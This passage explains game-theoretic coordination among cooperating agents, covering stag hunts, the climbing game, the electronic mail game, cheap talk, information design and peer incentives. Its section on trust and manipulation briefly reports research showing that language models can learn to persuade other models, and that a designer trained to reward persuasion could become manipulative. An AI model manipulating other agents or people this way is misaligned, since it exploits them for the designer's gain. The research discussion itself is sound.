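A shared goal can remove the tension between the two kinds of dominance. When both hunters care only about the total catch, a hunter who alone abandons the stag lowers the total by 8 − 3 = 5, and one who alone abandons the hares lowers it by 6 − 3 = 3. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 25 for stag and 9 for hares, so hunting stag is now both better and safer. The better equilibrium is also the safer one in every game with two players, two actions and identical payoffs, because leaving either equilibrium leads to one of the same two mismatched outcomes, and the loss is always greater from the better equilibrium.

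This reassuring result does not extend to larger teams. Suppose a stag worth 40 needs ten hunters, any of whom could catch a hare worth 3 instead, and all ten care only about the total. A hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that all nine others will do so is above 3/40, or 7.5%. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must be about 75% likely to do so, because 0.75 to the ninth power is about 0.075. If each of them tosses a coin instead, the chance that all nine choose stag is 1 in 512, and the hare is a much better choice. A firm that adds agents to a task that needs all of them can therefore make the safe but worse solution more attractive, even though every agent shares the firm's goal exactly.

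### Learning from a shared score

Adding a third action can also make the best outcome hard to reach, even for two agents. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the *climbing game*. Both agents receive the number in the cell where their choices meet.

| | Agent 2 plays *a* | Agent 2 plays *b* | Agent 2 plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
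| **Agent 1 plays *a*** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays *b*** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays *c*** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is obvious from the table, but the agents begin without it and have to learn by trial and error. A simple learner keeps a running estimate of what each of its own actions earns. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took, moving it part of the way towards the reward it received. This is a basic form of *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method.

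At first both agents explore, trying their actions more or less at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculated what agent 1 would then earn on average:

- *a*: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- *b*: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- *c*: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

Action *a*, which is necessary for the best outcome, looks like the worst choice. Agent 2's averages also favour *c*, so the agents soon settle on *c* together and earn 5. Agent 1 then discovers that *b* earns 6 while its partner plays *c*, and switches to *b*. Agent 2 finds that it can now earn 7 by playing *b* too. Both then stay with *b* and never reach 11, because either agent would get −30 by trying *a* alone.

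Claus and Boutilier proved that agents that share a goal and learn by trial and error will almost certainly end up in an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if they keep trying every action but explore less and less over time. They also warned that this guarantee may be of little practical use in complicated games, because each further step toward an equilibrium takes longer as exploration declines.

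Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that saw their partners' actions and recorded what each pair of choices earned, but this helped little. Such a learner can learn that a payoff of 11 is possible, but it still weighs each action by what it expects its partner to do, so it has no reason to try *a* if its partner has been playing *b*.

The difficulty in the climbing game comes from the problem of credit assignment. When agent 1 plays *a* and gets −30, the cause is the combination of both agents' actions, but agent 1 lowers its estimate of *a*. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura (2007) defined a more precise version of the problem called *action shadowing*, which occurs when an agent's apparently best action rules out a better joint result than any that action can lead to. In the climbing game, an agent that chooses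 *c* because it looks best misses the 11 points available through *a*.

Fulda and Ventura identify three causes of poor group behaviour: action shadowing; poor individual learning, in which an agent fails to find its best reply to what the others do; and equilibrium selection, in which several joint results are equally good and agents may aim for different ones. They proved that a group of cooperative Q-learners will behave optimally if all three are absent. Their definition of "cooperative" requires agents to agree only on which joint results are best, so it includes the stag hunt.

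Matignon and colleagues divided the problem into five parts, paying more attention to what happens while agents are still learning:

- *Pareto-selection*: several best solutions exist, and mixing them gives a worse result, as on the unmarked road.
- *Non-stationarity*: the other agents keep changing, so what an agent learned about its surroundings goes out of date.
- *Stochasticity*: rewards vary by chance, and an agent cannot tell bad luck from a partner's change of behaviour.
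- *Alter-exploration*: one agent's experiments disturb what the others are learning.
- *Shadowed equilibria*: possible penalties make a good solution look worse than a safe one, as in the climbing game.

Alter-exploration gets worse quickly as a group grows. If each of *n* agents experiments with probability ε, the chance that at least one is experimenting is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 10%, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. In the group of ten, an agent would see how well its usual action works when everyone else behaves normally only about a third of the time.

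The classification is useful because fixing one problem can worsen another. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of the climbing game and found that ordinary Q-learners reached the best outcome in only 16% of them. *Optimistic* learners, which remember the best reward for each action and ignore lower ones, reached it every time. But when the researchers replaced the 7 with random rewards that averaged 7, the optimistic learners' success rate fell to 7%, because they treated lucky rewards as typical. One method that adjusted its optimism based on experience still succeeded every time, but its success rate was only 58% when all the payoffs were random.

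The double order of bearings is mainly a problem of equilibrium selection, since it doesn't matter to the firm which agent buys them. If the agents learned from a joint score, they could also face action shadowing. Each might find that ordering often led to a surplus, and stop ordering altogether.

### Missing common knowledge

Agents that know the payoffs may still fail to coordinate if they are unsure what the others know. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an extreme example in which two players each choose A or B. On ordinary days both should choose A, and on rare days both should choose B. If both choose correctly, each earns, say, 2. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 3, and the other gets nothing.

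Only player 1 learns what kind of day it is. On a rare day, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1 in 100, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, then chooses an action.

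It seems that a few confirmations should be plenty. But Rubinstein proved that if player 1 chooses A on ordinary days, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose A on rare days too, however many messages have arrived. The argument goes one message at a time:

1. If player 2 has received nothing, the day is almost certainly ordinary, so player 2 chooses A.
2. Suppose player 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the message got lost (a chance of 0.01) or the confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). It is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that player 2 received nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would then lose player 1 about half a point on average even if player 2 would otherwise choose B, so player 1 chooses A and gets nothing.
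3. If player 2 has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, it is again slightly more likely that player 1 is in the position just described and will choose A. So player 2 chooses A as well.

The same reasoning applies after a hundred messages. The players still lack common knowledge, which David Lewis required for a convention. Each may know that the other knows that the day is rare, and so on for many levels, but the number of levels is always finite.

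The conclusion is fairly robust to changes in how messages are sent. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that it holds with more realistic timing and in some arrangements with more than two players. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes a solution in which a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of telling one who must then tell the other. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can then choose the riskier, more rewarding action without an endless series of confirmations.

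The result also depends on who bears the loss. In Rubinstein's game, a player who cautiously chooses A never loses anything. Suppose instead that *both* players lose 3 whenever their choices differ, as two agents of one principal might. Player 1 has sent one message, heard nothing, and expects player 2 to choose B if the message arrived. Player 1's expected loss is about 0.5 from choosing B and about 1.5 from choosing A. So player 1 should choose B, and one message is enough for both to choose B unless it gets lost. Always choosing A is still an equilibrium, so the agents again have to choose between a better equilibrium and a worse one, but unreliable messages no longer force them into the worse one.

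### When talk is enough

If one message can be enough, the simplest solution to most of these problems is for one agent to announce its plan and the others to follow it. Game theorists call such announcements *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that the effect of talk depends on the situation. It rejects two views common among economists, that talk generally leads to efficient results and that it is never credible.

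*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes a disagreement about when a listener should believe a speaker's plan. Joseph Farrell proposed that the plan need only be *self-committing*, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed will want to carry it out. "I will hunt stag" passes this test. Robert Aumann objected that the statement must also be *self-signalling*, meaning that only a speaker who intends to carry out the plan wants the listener to believe it.

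Aumann's objection matters in a version of the stag hunt in which a hare hunter earns more if the partner hunts stag, for example 8 instead of 7. A hunter who plans to hunt hares would then still say "I will hunt stag" to get the partner to hunt stag. But if the hunters share the total catch, a hare hunter has no reason to mislead the partner, because the total would drop from 14 (7 each) to 8. Sharing a goal therefore makes the announcement believable by Aumann's stricter test as well as Farrell's.

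In experiments with people, communication helped players coordinate but did not guarantee it. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* reports that communication moved players towards the better equilibrium, with some qualifications. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared cheap talk with letting players see what their opponents had done in the previous round. Both led to more coordination and higher payoffs than no information, but neither worked perfectly, and which worked better depended on the game.

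Even agents that announce their plans honestly may need time to coordinate. If both buying agents announce "I'll order" at the same moment, they are no better off than before. They could each pick a role at random and try again until their announcements fit, much as Craig Boutilier proposed in 1999 for agents choosing between equally good actions. Each attempt works half the time, so the chance that they are still stuck after five attempts is 1 in 32. This risk of delay would be fine for agents ordering bearings, but perhaps not for two cars about to meet.

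The agents also have to give words the same meaning. Lo points out that letting agents talk does not guarantee coordination. If each agent expects the other to ignore its messages, neither has a reason to speak meaningfully or to listen. Agents can learn to interpret each other's messages, but that again takes time and repeated contact.

Finally, models of cheap talk usually assume that the players know they are in a game together, but the two buying agents don't know that.

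### From theorems to real agents

A theorem can show that a failure is possible, or that a remedy works under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit a particular system. The argument for other-play was convincing until Treutlein and colleagues noticed that it assumed a single best answer. The argument also assumes that the partner uses other-play. An agent that chooses the 0.9 lever scores nothing with a partner trained by self-play, which always pulls one of the nine better levers.

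The theorems about learning apply to agents that update numerical estimates after many rounds of the same game. A language-model agent may face a task only once, and giving it an objective does not guarantee that it will act as if to maximise a payoff. It also reads a task description full of names, which other-play deliberately ignores. These names may help it find a focal point or, as Hayler and colleagues found, push its choices in arbitrary directions.

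The theorems also don't show how often failures happen. The failure in the electronic mail game depends on players following a long chain of reasoning and expecting their partners to do the same. Two players who went ahead after the first confirmation would nearly always succeed. A firm would have to run two buying agents built on current models to find out whether both would order the bearings.

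## Information design, or choosing what each agent is told

Two drivers reach a crossroads at the same moment. They crash if both go and waste time if both wait, so, like the buying agents, they need to do different things. A traffic light solves this by showing green to one driver and red to the other. The light can't force anyone to stop, but a driver who sees red waits because the other driver presumably sees green and is about to go.

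The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the theory of such correlation devices in 1974. In a *correlated equilibrium*, agents receive signals, and each does best to follow its own as long as the others follow theirs. Suppose the firm gains 1 if exactly one of its two buying agents orders bearings, and 0 otherwise. If each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to order, the firm gains 0.5 on average. If both agents see a note that names one of them at random, and only the named agent orders, the firm gains 1, and neither agent can improve on that by disobeying. But ignoring the note is also an equilibrium, because if one agent tosses a coin regardless, the firm gains 0.5 on average whether or not the other follows the note.

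A traffic light can work without any information about the roads, but *information design* also covers designers who know something the agents don't, such as which road is blocked, and must decide how much to tell them. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) contrasts it with mechanism design, in which the designer changes the game, for example by adding payments, and takes what the players know as given. An information designer changes what the players know and leaves the game as it is.

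### Persuading one agent

The simplest case has one designer and one agent. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and clears the other 40. An implicated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough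 for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate rises to 60%.

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and ends up with no false beliefs about the odds. But the prosecutor has to commit to the method in advance. A prosecutor who could choose what to report after learning the truth would always report guilt, so the judge would ignore the reports.

### Many agents and the obedience condition

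Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, set out the version with many agents, whose payoffs can depend on one another's choices. Events happen in this order:

1. The designer commits to a rule for what to tell each agent in each possible state of the world.
2. The state occurs. For example, the road turns out to be clear.
3. Each agent privately receives the message that the rule produces.
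4. Each agent works out what the message implies and chooses an action.

The designer can limit its messages to recommended actions. Any message leads an agent to take some action, so the designer can recommend that action directly, provided that the agent will want to follow the recommendation.

That proviso is the *obedience condition*. Let ψ(θ) be the probability of state θ, and let σ(*a* | θ) be the probability that the rule recommends the combination of actions *a* in that state. Write *a*ᵢ for the part addressed to agent *i*, *a*₋ᵢ for the part addressed to everyone else, and *u*ᵢ for agent *i*'s payoff. The rule is obedient if

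Σ ψ(θ) σ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ | θ) [*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ, θ) − *u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

for every agent *i*, every action *a*ᵢ that the rule might recommend to it, and every alternative *b*ᵢ. The sum runs over all states and all recommendations to the others. In words, an agent that receives a recommendation, and expects the others to obey theirs, can't do better on average by choosing something else. If there is only one possible state, this reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

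Among the obedient rules, the designer wants the one with the highest value of

Σ ψ(θ) σ(*a* | θ) *v*(*a*, θ),

where *v* is the designer's own payoff. The only unknowns are the probabilities σ. Both expressions multiply each of them by a known number and add up the results, and nowhere does one unknown multiply another. The probabilities must also be at least zero and sum to one in each state. This makes the design problem a *linear programme*, a standard kind of optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve.

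Whether the designer should speak publicly or privately depends on how the agents affect one another. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a government that wants two firms to invest. Good and bad times are equally likely. A firm that invests gains 0.6 in good times and loses 1 in bad times, so neither would invest without more information. The government can always get both to invest in good times, and it can get some investment in bad times by sometimes sending the same message as in good times. If each firm gains an extra 0.1 when the other also invests, the government does best to send its message publicly, and both firms invest in 78% of bad times. If each firm instead loses 0.1 when the other invests, the government does best to advise each firm privately. In bad times it tells one firm, chosen at random, to invest, and that firm doesn't know whether times are good or whether the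 other firm is investing.

The stag hunt resembles the case with the bonus because each hunter wants the others to join, so a public announcement suits it. The bearings example resembles the case with the penalty.

### A worked example with two roads

*Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025) showed that well-chosen information can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain. In a small example, many agents drive to the same place, and each wants to arrive as soon as possible. The slow road always takes 20 minutes. The fast road is equally likely to be clear or blocked. It takes 20*x* minutes when clear, where *x* is the share of agents using it, and 60 minutes when blocked.

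If the agents don't know whether the fast road is blocked, they all take the slow road, which takes 20 minutes, because the fast road takes at least 30 minutes on average even when it is nearly empty. If they do know, they avoid the fast road when it is blocked. When it is clear, it is faster than the slow road until every agent is on it, so they all take it and the trip still takes 20 minutes, the same as if they had known nothing.

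Now suppose a designer sees whether the fast road is blocked and sends each agent a private recommendation. When the road is blocked, everyone is told "slow". When it is clear, a random half are told "fast" and the other half "slow". If everyone obeys when the road is clear, the fast road takes 10 minutes and the slow road takes 20, so the average trip takes 15 minutes.

| What agents learn | Average when clear | Average when blocked | Overall average |
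|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Private recommendations | 15 | 20 | 17.5 |

Both recommendations pass the obedience test. An agent told "fast" knows that the road is clear, because the designer never says "fast" otherwise, and 10 minutes is better than 20. An agent told "slow" can't be sure. Out of 100 trips, the road is blocked on 50, and the agent always hears "slow" on those. It is clear on the other 50, and the agent hears "slow" on 25 of them. The chance that the road is clear is therefore 25/75, or one in three. Taking the fast road anyway would cost on average

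(1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 60) = 43.3 minutes,

so the agent does better to accept 20.

No rule could bring the average below 17.5 minutes, even if the designer could choose each car's road directly. If a share *s* of the cars use the clear road, the average time is 20 − 20*s* + 20*s*², which is lowest at *s* = 1/2.

Public messages can't help here, so the gain comes entirely from telling different agents different things. Suppose a broadcast leaves all agents with the same estimate of the odds. If some of them still take the slow road, the fast road can't be quicker on average, because they would switch if it were. Everybody therefore expects to spend 20 minutes. All of them take the fast road only if they are certain that it is clear, and then it takes 20 minutes as well.

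The designer also doesn't have to reach everyone. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) studies two parallel routes on which some travellers have no access to the signal or choose not to use it. In the example above, agents who hear nothing take the slow road, so the designer can still get half the traffic onto a clear fast road as long as at least half the agents listen. Agents who can see the road for themselves are a bigger problem. If every agent could see that the fast road was clear, they would all crowd onto it again, whatever the designer recommended.

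### When agents share a goal

The drivers above each care about their own time. If all the agents and the designer instead want the same thing, a simple argument supports telling every agent everything. Agents that know more can always act as if they knew less, so the best joint plan with full information is at least as good as the best one with partial information. That plan is also an equilibrium, because no agent could raise the shared payoff by departing from it alone.

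The argument assumes that the agents will find the best plan and all follow the same one. Agents can miscoordinate when this assumption fails. Suppose the drivers all work for one delivery firm and want to minimise the fleet's average time. They all know that the fast road is clear and that exactly half of them should use it, but nothing determines which half. If *n* agents each toss a coin to choose a road, the average time is 15 + 5/*n* minutes. For two agents that is 17.5, because half the time they choose the same road. For a hundred it is 15.05, and a designer could barely improve on that. But if all hundred run on the same model and reason their way to the same road, the average goes back up to 20.

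A correlation device fixes this without hiding anything. The firm can tell all its agents that the road is clear and list who should take it. So the case for withholding information from agents with a common interest is weaker than the two-road example suggests. It applies mainly when the agents would ignore the list or never see it.

Bergemann and Morris normally assume that the designer can choose which equilibrium the agents play. They cite work by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva that instead assumes agents settle on the worst one. A designer worried about this looks for information that rules out the bad equilibria, and Kamenica notes that simple recommendations may then not be enough.

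The other reason to withhold information is that agents have limited attention. An agent that has to read 10,000 lines of stock records may miss the one that matters. Kamenica connects this with research on *rational inattention*, which studies decision-makers who need effort to process information. The same model describes persuasion when the designer and the agent have different goals and processing information takes no effort, and inattention when they share a goal but processing does take effort. A designer who shares the agents' goal might therefore leave out less important information to help them notice the rest.

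### Simulated learners

The theory assumes that agents calculate probabilities correctly and know the designer's rule. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents could learn both roles by trial and error. A *sender* sees the whole situation but can only send messages to a *receiver*, which sees less but takes all the actions. Neither starts out knowing what the messages mean.

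Learning makes the problem harder in two ways. Whenever the sender changes what it says, the receiver's past experience becomes misleading. An untrained sender's messages are also mostly random, so the receiver may learn to ignore them, and the sender then has no reason to improve. Lin and colleagues changed the sender's training to address both problems. The sender takes into account how each message shifts the receiver's choices, and it loses reward for messages that violate a version of the obedience condition.

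One test was a standard problem with the same structure as the courtroom. A professor recommends students to a company. A third of the students are strong. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. Lin and colleagues compared five training methods, using at least 15 runs for each curve they report and including the runs that failed. The results matched three outcomes that theory describes:

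| Training method | What the pair learned | Professor's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the obedience condition (two methods) | The company hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Sender trained only on the company's reward | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| With the obedience condition (two methods) | All strong students and nearly half the weak ones get good letters | about 2/3 | about 0 |

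Without the obedience condition, then, persuasion would have had the same result as silence. But the last two rows have the same total, so compared with honesty, persuasion only moved the gains from the company to the professor.

In the other test, the receiver moved around a small grid looking for green apples. The sender could see all the apples, and its goal was to get the receiver to collect red ones. Here the sender needed both the obedience condition and the part of the training that tracked the receiver's responses. In a further comparison, the sender earned less reward the more the receiver could see, as the theory predicts.

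In some runs of the professor's task, the message 1 came to mean "strong student", and in others it meant "weak". Each pair understood its own code, but a company from one run would presumably misread a professor from a run with the opposite code, just as Hu and colleagues' self-play agents failed with unfamiliar partners. An information designer whose messages have no fixed meaning can therefore cause miscoordination.

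Each of these experiments had only one receiver, so they don't show that information design helps a group coordinate. Lin and colleagues defined a version with several receivers but did not test it. They note that a sender could take the sum of everyone's payoffs as its reward, which is closer to what a firm would want.

### Recommendations to people

*Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) tested private recommendations on groups of people whose choices affected one another's payoffs. In each round, five participants chose between two boxes, and the state was good or bad with equal probability. Box A paid 30 points in the good state and 10 in the bad one. Box B paid 30 − 5*X* points in either state, where *X* was the number of people who chose it. The group earns the most points when nobody chooses box B in the good state and two people choose it in the bad state. After ten ordinary rounds, 85 of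 the 170 participants played ten more with recommendations designed to produce those numbers. The other 85 instead paid a tax of 5 points whenever they chose box B.

Participants followed 75% of the recommendations. Yet in the bad state, the average number in box B rose from 1.73, slightly too few, to 2.49, too many. Lu attributes this to participants who were told to choose A but chose B, betting that most others would obey and leave it uncrowded.

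The obedience condition helps explain why they were tempted. A participant told "A" should have put the chance of the good state at 62.5%. If everyone else obeyed, choosing A would earn an average of 0.625 × 30 + 0.375 × 10 = 22.5 points, and choosing B would earn 0.625 × 25 + 0.375 × 15 = 21.25. Obeying was better by only 1.25 points, and Lu did not give participants the exact probabilities. In the two-road example, by contrast, disobeying "slow" more than doubles the journey. A designer who doubts the agents' arithmetic should probably choose a rule that makes obeying better by a wide margin, even if a rule with a narrower margin is better in theory.

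Lu concludes that the recommendations backfired, reporting that they lowered the average group total from 92.8 points to 87.3, while the tax raised it from 93.0 to 95.7. These totals don't fit the rest of the results. Applying the payoff formula to the reported choices gives a rise from about 97 to about 101 with recommendations, and about 100 with the tax if the tax itself doesn't count as a loss. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants could see the state before choosing. If they could, the recommendations gave them no new information. The overshoot in the bad state is a more credible finding than the drop in totals.

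### Computing the best rule

Software can solve a linear programme quickly relative to its size, but the programme can become very large. Thirty agents with two possible actions each have more than a billion combinations of actions, and a rule needs a probability for each combination in every state. Kamenica reports that Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu proved in 2016 that the general problem is extremely hard to compute even with one agent.

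Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, and many practical problems have structure that makes them easier. If the thirty agents are interchangeable drivers, only the number on each road matters, which leaves 31 possibilities per state. Dughmi and Xu also found an efficient method for problems with symmetric actions, and another for designers who will accept a nearly optimal result from agents that ignore tiny gains from disobeying.

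Less of this work applies to agents that interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) observed that most computational studies had assumed that agents' choices didn't affect one another, and that the few exceptions considered only public messages. The paper began to fill this gap by studying games in which each player picks one of several resources that can become congested.

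Choosing what to tell agents is harder when they act repeatedly, because what an agent does now changes what the designer can usefully say later. In *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems*, Sun and Nayyar (2025) work backwards from the last step, solving a linear programme for each time step and each set of facts the agents might all know by then. Under certain assumptions about who knows what, this gives the best messaging rule if agents care only about their immediate reward. If they look ahead, it gives a rule that they will follow but not necessarily the best one.

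### What agents already believe

A designer also needs to know what the agents believed before the message arrived. The two-road calculation assumed that they thought the fast road was equally likely to be clear or blocked. If an agent instead starts with a probability *q* that it is clear, after hearing "slow" it puts the probability at *q*/(2 − *q*). Staying on the slow road is still better as long as *q* is at most 8/9. The designer therefore needs to know little more than that the agents aren't almost certain the fast road is clear.

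*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies a designer and an agent who start with different beliefs. It shows that, for a broad class of problems, the designer can nearly always gain from providing some information, even to an agent whose mistake already works in the designer's favour. Kamenica calls this result striking, but it assumes that the designer knows what the mistake is. *Information Design in Smooth Games*, by Smolin and Yamashita (2026), identifies a class of games in which the designer doesn't need to know the starting beliefs. If the players are in symmetric positions and the uncertain quantity matters equally to all of them, targeted disclosure is the best policy whatever those beliefs are.

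### Trust and manipulation

Commitment is probably the least realistic assumption for a prosecutor, who would always like to cheat. It matters much less for a designer who wants what is best for the group. In the two-road example, the recommendations are the best possible whether the fast road is clear or blocked, so a designer who only wants to cut the average journey time has no reason to break the rule after seeing the road. The agents still need to believe that this is the designer's goal. A firm that directs its own agents can usually convince them of this more easily than a navigation company that earns money from the shops along one of the routes.

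When the designer's interests do differ from the agents', something else has to keep the designer honest. Kamenica's examples include schools' published grading policies and American prosecutors' legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the defendant. A designer who deals with many agents over time may also have a reputation to protect. Lin and colleagues point out that reputation works only if agents who have dealt with the designer can warn those who haven't.

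Information design can also become manipulation. Obedience guarantees only that following the designer is no worse for an agent than ignoring the messages. The judge who faces the sloppy investigation reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as with no investigation. The prosecutor gets all the benefit, and the obedience condition doesn't cover the 30 innocent people who go to prison, because they aren't players.

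Language models can learn to do this. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) had models try to shift another model's opinions on debating topics. Stronger models shifted opinions more, and reinforcement learning brought a small model close to the level of large ones. The small model's skill also carried over to other kinds of receiver. A designer built on a language model could therefore become manipulative simply because its training rewarded successful persuasion.

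One remedy is to require that advice benefit its recipient by a set margin, beyond what is needed for the recipient to follow it. Lin and colleagues imposed this requirement on the professor's letters to the company and found that larger margins made the letters more honest, up to a point. Agents could also enforce such a margin themselves by refusing to act on advice that barely helps them.

### The wording of a message

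In all of these models, a message's effect depends only on how often it appears in each state, so "slow" and "we suggest the slow road today" would have the same effect. That is doubtful for people and for language-model agents, whose choices Hayler and colleagues changed by rewording a task. Researchers have begun to test disclosure rules on such agents, and wording is one thing they have to control.

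Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, extended the theory to cover how messages are worded. They defined *framing* as a message that doesn't depend on the state but still changes the receiver's initial belief. In their example, a clothing brand's slogan is framing because it is the same for every product, while a discount on a particular product is a signal about its quality. They proved that finding even a roughly optimal framing for a fixed signalling rule is computationally hard. A slight change in the receiver's initial belief can also change the result sharply. Choosing the framing and the signalling rule together is easier, and small errors then have only a limited effect.

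In the two-road example, suppose every recommendation comes with a cheerful preface about how well traffic is flowing, and this makes the agents start out 95% sure that the fast road is clear. That is above the limit of 8/9, so agents told "slow" would start switching to the fast road, even though the designer's rule and the roads haven't changed. A designer who knew about the effect could adjust by sending 68% of agents to the fast road when it is clear, instead of 50%. Hearing "slow" would then be stronger evidence of a blockage, so the agents would obey again, and the average journey would take 17.8 minutes instead of 17.5.

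Dütting and colleagues used language models to suggest framings and predict how receivers would react to them, and tested the approach on the advertising example. Their evidence on how well the models predict these reactions is preliminary. If the receivers are language-model agents, a designer could measure their reactions instead of predicting them, by giving copies of an agent the same recommendation in different words.

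## Peer incentivisation, or agents that reward one another

Information design leaves payoffs alone, whereas peer incentivisation changes them by having agents pay or penalise one another.

In the stag hunt, a hunter should go after stag only if the chance that the partner will do the same is above 75%. Suppose that before setting out, each hunter promises to pay the other an amount *g* for hunting stag, and neither can back out. Two stag hunters each pay *g* and receive *g*, so they still end up with 4. A lone stag hunter now gets *g* instead of nothing, and the partner who went after hare keeps 3 − *g*. If *g* is 2, the payoffs become:

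| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **A hunts hare** | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |

A promise to compensate a deserted partner, like the one considered earlier, leads to the same payoffs, so stag is again the better choice if the chance that the partner hunts stag is above (3 − *g*)/4.

A promise of 2 therefore lowers the threshold from 3/4 to 1/4. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare now expects 3 from the stag and 2 from the hare. The total payoff in each cell is still 8, 3 or 6, because the promise only transfers 2 from a hunter who leaves for the hare to one who stays with the stag.

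So payments can help with miscoordination, although researchers have mostly studied them as a remedy for conflict. The standard example of conflict is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each promises to pay 2 to a partner who cooperates, a lone defector's payoff drops to −2 and a lone cooperator's rises to −1. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

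Payments help less when several solutions are equally good. Suppose the two buying agents have separate budgets, and each gains 1 if exactly one of them orders bearings. Agent A could promise to pay B 2 if both hold back. B then earns 1 by holding back if A orders and 2 if A doesn't, in each case 1 more than by ordering. So B holds back, A orders, and nobody pays. But if B makes the same promise at the same moment, the two payments cancel out and the original problem remains. Such a promise works as an announcement backed by money, and like other announcements, it fails when both agents make it at once.

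### Learning what to pay

Hunters who know all the payoffs can calculate a suitable promise, but agents that learn by trial and error have to discover both how to act and which actions to reward in others. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built agents that learn both and tested them in a game they call the Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1 for doing so. The best possible total is 9, and neither agent has a reason to pull the lever unless the other makes it worthwhile.

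The obvious approach is to add a "give reward" action and have agents learn when to use it through ordinary reinforcement learning. However, a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually spread over many episodes (complete rounds of play), while ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by what happens in the same episode. The agent that gives a reward may therefore learn from the immediate loss but not from the later benefit.

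Yang and colleagues instead gave each agent a separate *incentive function*, trained in a repeating cycle:

1. The agents play an episode. Each agent's incentive function takes in what the agent sees and what the others do, and produces a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Each recipient adds these rewards to its own and updates its behaviour in the usual way. If θ stands for the numbers that determine its behaviour, the update is θ′ = θ + β*f*, where *f* is the direction that raises its total reward, payments included, and β is the size of the step.
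3. The agents play another episode with their updated behaviour.
4. Each payer adjusts the settings of its incentive function, η, to increase its own earnings in the new episode minus a charge for the rewards it gave in the old one.

For the last step, the payer needs to know how a small change in η would have affected its new earnings, *J*. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer as a sum over all recipients:

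∂*J*/∂η = Σ (∂θ′/∂η) × (∂*J*/∂θ′).

Here ∂θ′/∂η measures how much a slightly different reward would have changed the recipient's behaviour, and ∂*J*/∂θ′ measures how much that change matters to the giver. If either is zero, the reward achieves nothing for the giver, and the penalty for giving it pushes the reward towards zero.

Over 20 runs, pairs of these agents came close to the maximum of 9, and groups of three, in which two agents have to pull the lever, came close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners never found the cooperative solution, and learners with a "give reward" action found it only sometimes. As in the bearings problem, agents in the Escape Room need to take different roles. The rewards these agents gave one another determined who did what, since the agent that ended up at the lever received rewards for pulling it and almost nothing for anything else.

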